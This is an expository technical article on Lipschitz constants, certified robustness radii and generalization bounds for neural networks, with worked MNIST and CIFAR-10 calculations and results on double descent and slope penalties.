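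Suppose the inputs lie in a plane, a = ½, and k = 10. Nine neighbours have the correct target +1 and are about 1 away, and the tenth, at distance t, has the wrong target −1. The wrong target determines the prediction only where t^(−½) exceeds 9, which is within 1/81 ≈ 0.012 of that training point. This disc covers about 0.015% of the area of a disc of radius 1. Near its centre the score is roughly −1 + 18·√t, whose slope becomes infinite as t approaches 0. The rule therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the argument gives no certified radius around this point.

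Belkin and colleagues prove that if k grows at a suitable rate with the training set and a is less than d/2, the rule's error approaches the lowest possible error, and for regression it does so at the best possible rate. They also prove that if labels are noisy everywhere, an interpolating classifier whose accuracy approaches the optimum eventually has misclassified points arbitrarily close to every input. These points occupy a vanishing share of the space, so they barely affect accuracy, but an adversary can find them.

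A cruder way to get an accurate exact fit is to take an accurate function and add an extremely narrow spike at each training point, as *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression* (2022) points out. The spikes hardly change the average error. *Mind the spikes* (2023) proves that such steepness is sometimes necessary. For regression on noisy data of a fixed dimension, kernel methods and very wide networks can fit the data exactly and still approach the optimal error only if the learned function's derivatives are large enough.

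A network can also be accurate without being robust when every label is right. In Prach and Lampert's artificial dataset, an arbitrary rule sets the label from d − 1 coordinates, each randomly +1 or −1, and the last coordinate is the label times a small number δ. Dividing the last coordinate by δ gives an exact fit that is always right, but with δ = 0.01 its slope is 100 and its certified radius is only 0.01.

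To prove that robust learning is hard here, Prach and Lampert consider an adversary who sets the last coordinate to 0, which moves the input by only δ. The classifier must then work out the label from the other coordinates. If their combination is not in the training data, the rules that fit the data are evenly split between the two labels, so no method does better than chance on average. The training set contains at most n of the 2^(d−1) combinations, so average accuracy under this attack is at most ½ + n/2^d. In 50 dimensions, even 75% accuracy requires at least 280 trillion examples. A perfectly robust classifier does exist, which rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and applies the true rule, but the learner does not know that rule.

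Prach and Lampert looked for a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained ordinary networks on the following subsets of the 3,072 components.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

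Directions in which the images barely differ thus contain enough information for high accuracy, but a small perturbation can erase that information. When the images kept only the first 16 components and those after the 512th, ordinary training reached 86% test accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. The experiment does not show how much a network trained on complete images relies on the low-variance directions.

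In the same study, a small Lipschitz constant neither guaranteed high test accuracy nor prevented it. A network with a constant of at most 1 fitted almost all CIFAR-10 training images with a certified radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Another design with the same limit reached 93.2% test accuracy with a loss function chosen for accuracy, and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with one chosen for robustness. A large certified radius at the training points is therefore not enough by itself for high test accuracy, and it isn't necessary either. The full set of Lipschitz premises is sufficient, but their failure at a test point is not evidence that the network misclassifies it.

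## How tight the guarantees are in measurements

In *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, Bapu, Chen and colleagues compare a Lipschitz bound with the measured test error of the same networks. The bound limits the average squared error on the test set instead of counting the test points inside certified balls.

### A bound on squared error

Write the network as f(x) = g(W₁x + b₁), where W₁ and b₁ are the weights and bias of the first layer and g stands for all later steps. For a test example (x, y) and a training example (x_i, y_i) that the network fits exactly,

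f(x) − y = (f(x) − f(x_i)) + (y_i − y).

The first bracket has a length of at most Lip(g)·‖W₁(x − x_i)‖, where Lip(g) is the Lipschitz constant of g. The second is the difference between the two labels. With C = max(1, Lip(g)), this gives

‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ C · (‖W₁(x − x_i)‖ + ‖y − y_i‖).

The inequality holds for every training example, so we can use the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Squaring both sides and averaging over the test set gives the theorem:

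average squared test error ≤ C² · average of minᵢ (‖W₁(x − x_i)‖ + ‖y − y_i‖)².

The label term replaces the premise that paired images have the same label. One-hot vectors for different classes are √2 apart, so pairing a test image with a training image of another class adds at least 2 to the squared sum. Because C is never below 1, reducing g's Lipschitz constant below 1 doesn't improve the bound.

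Bapu and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, using networks with 784 inputs, 784 hidden ReLU units, 10 outputs and no biases. They trained on up to 550 images and measured the error on a fixed set of 20 test images. They replaced Lip(g) with an upper bound on it, the spectral norm of the second weight matrix. The table gives the ratio of the bound to the actual squared error for training sets of 20 to 200 images.

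| Network | Lowest ratio | Average ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed by formula | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| Constructed by formula, then trained | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| Trained from random weights | 29.21 | 34.51 | 48.09 |

### Why one kind of network gives a tight bound

The constructed network is almost linear. If the training images are linearly independent, which requires at least as many pixels as images, some matrix A maps every training image exactly to its one-hot label. The first layer applies A and the later layers only copy the result, so for an input x the network returns Ax with negative scores replaced by zero. Adding more copying layers changes neither the function nor the bound, and in this sense the bound does not depend on the architecture.

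For this network, the bound is close to circular. The first layer sends each training image to its label, so ‖W₁(x − x_i)‖ is the distance from Ax to y_i. By the triangle inequality, the sum in the bound is at least ‖Ax − y‖, and it equals this value for any training image with the right label. Every training set contained all ten digits, so such an image always existed, and the bound is exactly the squared test error the network would have without its ReLU.

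ReLU can only reduce this error, because no target is negative. A ratio of 1.22 means that removing negative scores cut the squared error by about 18%. Without the ReLU, the ratio would be exactly 1. Computing the bound requires Ax and the correct label for each test image, which are enough to compute the error itself. The bound is the extreme case of closeness in feature space, in which the features are practically the network's outputs.

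Training the constructed network further barely changed the ratio, as expected. The network already fits every example exactly, so the gradient of the squared error, which SGD uses to update the weights, is zero.

A network trained from random weights does not have this structure. Its first layer maps training images of the same digit to different points, and the bound assumes that the second layer amplifies every remaining difference as much as it can. Since the ratio compares squares, 34.5 means that the bound overestimates the typical output error about sixfold. Bapu and colleagues attribute this to the spectral norm being a poor substitute for Lip(g). That is plausible, but even the exact Lip(g) would describe only the worst direction, which could also make the bound loose. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

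The constructed networks had the tighter bound, but networks trained from random weights had lower test errors on all but the smallest training sets.

### From squared error to accuracy

A small ratio of the bound to the actual error does not by itself guarantee any accuracy. A wrong prediction has a squared error of at least ½, because the output must be at least 1/√2 from the one-hot target. The share of wrong predictions is therefore at most twice the average squared error, so a bound of ½ or more on that average guarantees no accuracy. For example, a network that gives all ten digits a score of 0.1 on every image has a squared error of 0.9. A bound of 1.1 would be only about 22% above the actual error, but it would still be too large to guarantee any accuracy.

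At a ratio of 34.5, the bound falls below ½ only if the measured squared error is below 0.0145. With 20 test images, a single mistake raises the average squared error to at least 0.025, so at this ratio the bound can guarantee some accuracy only if the network classifies all 20 images correctly.

The average squared error can also be large when every prediction is right. If the correct class gets a score of 3 and the others get 0, the squared error is 4. A few such images can make the bound useless for the whole test set, whereas a count of test points inside certified balls falls only by the number of those images.

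### One calculation from end to end

We can check the original form of the argument on a small MNIST classifier, using slope bounds that Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) published in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. The network has three hidden layers of 128 units with ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. They trained it with cross-entropy and a penalty on the input Jacobian, and it classifies at least 98% of test images correctly.

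The product of the layers' spectral norms is 236.43. Xu and Sivaranjani also computed local bounds that hold in balls around 20 sampled inputs, with radii from 1/256 to ½. On average, these local bounds certified a radius 6.14 times as large as the product did.

We can bound the radii without knowing the margins, which cross-entropy does not determine. The local bounds hold only out to a distance of 0.5, so the average local radius is at most 0.5, and the average radius from the product is at most 0.5/6.14 ≈ 0.081. The margins in this network therefore average at most 27.

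Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, report the average squared difference per pixel between an image and its nearest neighbour in a separate training set. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical Euclidean distance of 3.7 for MNIST images 28 pixels wide and 4.2 for those 32 pixels wide. For CIFAR-10 the distance is about 9.9, close to the 9 that follows from Prach and Lampert's power law.

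If the balls around training images are no larger than those around the 20 sampled inputs, their radius is at most 0.5, less than a seventh of the typical distance. Yang and colleagues' random-label experiment limits how many test images balls of this size can reach. In that experiment, the largest pixel difference between an MNIST test image and the nearest training image with a different label averaged 0.904. No pixel can differ by more than 1, and images within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 differ by at most 0.5 in every pixel, so at most 19% of test images can be that close to a training image with a different label. Allowing for neighbours that happened to get the same random label raises the limit to about 21%.

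The true share is probably far smaller. Suppose the median distance is 3.7 and the chance of finding another image within a distance r grows as r⁷, where 7 is the lowest of the dimension estimates for MNIST. Then fewer than one test image in a million would have a training image within ½, though a few near-duplicates could raise this share.

The last row of the table uses a more generous radius, assuming that every training image has a certified ball of radius 1.58. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) trained MNIST networks specifically to withstand changes of that length.

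| Source of the radius | Certified radius | Typical distance (3.7) divided by radius | Estimated guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | at most 0.081 on average | at least 45 | practically 0% |
| Local slope bounds | at most 0.5 | at least 7.4 | practically 0%, and at most 21% |
| Training for certified robustness | 1.58, if every image reached it | 2.3 | about 0.2% |

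The network in the first two rows has a measured accuracy of at least 98%. Wrong labels on nearby training images explain little of the difference between measured and guaranteed accuracy, since the 1-NN ceiling for MNIST is 96.9%.

### The share of slope and the share of distance

In this example, the radius from the product is at least 45 times too small to reach a typical test image. Better slope bounds make the radius 6.14 times larger, but it is still at least 7.4 times too small.

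Better estimates of a global constant would probably not enlarge the guaranteed radius much further. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, examined one output of another MNIST network, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. The product bound was 691.5, their best upper bound was 88.3, and the steepest slope they found by sampling was 84.2. They measured input changes by the largest change to any pixel, so only the ratios between these figures carry over to Euclidean distance. The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so knowing it exactly would make the radius at most 8.2 times the one from the product bound, and their upper bound already makes it 7.8 times as large.

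On CIFAR-10, distance accounts for more of the gap. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product bound of 727.09 and a largest observed slope of 19.28, so a perfect slope estimate could enlarge the radius at most 38-fold. Even with a slope of 19.28, the margin would have to be about 270 for the radius to reach a typical test image at a distance of 9.9. A network that interpolates one-hot targets has a margin of 1. For a network trained with cross-entropy, a margin of 10 means predicted odds of at least 22,000 to 1 against any other class, and the radius would still be 27 times too small.

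Much of the steepness is also real. Khromov and Singh moved training images by up to 0.5 in harmful directions for a CIFAR-10 network of width 40. For the worst image, the output changed by 87 per unit of distance over the whole step, while the largest slope at any training image was 106. Any valid upper bound on that network's global slope must therefore be at least 106.

For deep networks such as ResNet50, the slope estimates differ by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes the guarantee useless whatever the distances are.

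### Slope and test error in double descent

The slope can rise and fall with the test error even when the bound is far too loose to guarantee anything. The clearest evidence comes from double descent, a pattern that appears when researchers train networks of increasing size. Test error first falls, then rises to a peak near the smallest size that can fit all the training data, and then falls again.

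Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured slope across series of networks of increasing size. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. To isolate the effect of size, they used a fixed learning rate and no explicit regularization, such as weight decay. In every setting, the slope at the training points peaked near the size at which the network first fitted the data, then fell along with the test error. The product of the layer norms also peaked near that size.

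Khromov and Singh's empirical Lipschitz constant is the root-mean-square slope at the training points, but they found the same pattern for the largest slope, across several architectures and with both cross-entropy and squared-error loss.

The growth of certified balls cannot explain this correlation. With a margin of 10, the slopes that Khromov and Singh observed on CIFAR-10, 756 at width 10 and 106 at width 40, would allow certified radii of at most 0.009 and 0.07. Both are below 0.098, the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between a CIFAR-10 test image and a training image with a different random label, even when only the most different pixel counts. The guaranteed accuracy is so close to zero at both widths that it is practically the same, while the test loss differs considerably between them.

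Khromov and Singh suggest an explanation that does not involve nearby training points. Networks trained from different random starting weights give different outputs for the same input, and this variance adds to the expected test error. They prove that

average variance ≤ 3·(C₁² + C₂²)·(average of ‖x‖²) + constant,

where C₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the averaged network and C₂ is the mean constant of the individual networks. A steep function leaves more room for disagreement between training runs. In their experiments on short one-dimensional signals, the variance accounted for most of the peak in test error, while the error of the averaged network hardly depended on width. The inequality is loose and gives only an upper limit, so it makes the correlation plausible without proving that steepness causes the variance.

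Their interventions are better evidence of a causal effect. On the same signals, they capped the product of the layer norms and multiplied the outputs by a constant so that the networks could still fit the data. This reduced the peaks in both slope and test loss. In another experiment, penalizing the largest slope at the training points lowered the test loss while the product bound barely changed. So in small networks, reducing the slope near the data can lower the test loss even if no available bound guarantees it.

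### Ranking networks by slope

Whether the smoother of two networks is also the more accurate one depends on why their slopes differ. The double-descent experiments compare networks of different sizes trained on the same data with the same procedure, but other comparisons give different results.

Khromov and Singh trained networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 while shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels. At first, more noise made a network of a given width steeper, because it had to fit more contradictory examples. Once there was too much noise for it to fit, the slope fell again. For example, if labels of +1 and −1 are completely random, the best prediction under squared error is 0 everywhere, which has a slope of zero and no predictive value. Very wide networks also fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones, although nobody can predict random labels.

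Changing the scale of the outputs can also change the slope without affecting accuracy. Khromov and Singh applied softmax to the outputs of a network trained with cross-entropy. The slope fell sharply, but every prediction stayed the same because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

Slope penalties can make networks more robust without making them more accurate, as in Finlay and colleagues' experiments. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one with a Jacobian penalty and one without. The penalized network had lower local slope bounds and withstood more attacks on test images at every tested radius, but both networks had about the same accuracy, at least 98%.

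A strong Lipschitz penalty can greatly reduce accuracy on harder datasets. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalizes a network when the distance between two images' features is too large relative to the distance between the images. Making the penalty 100 times stronger lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette-160, a set of small photographs from ten ImageNet classes.
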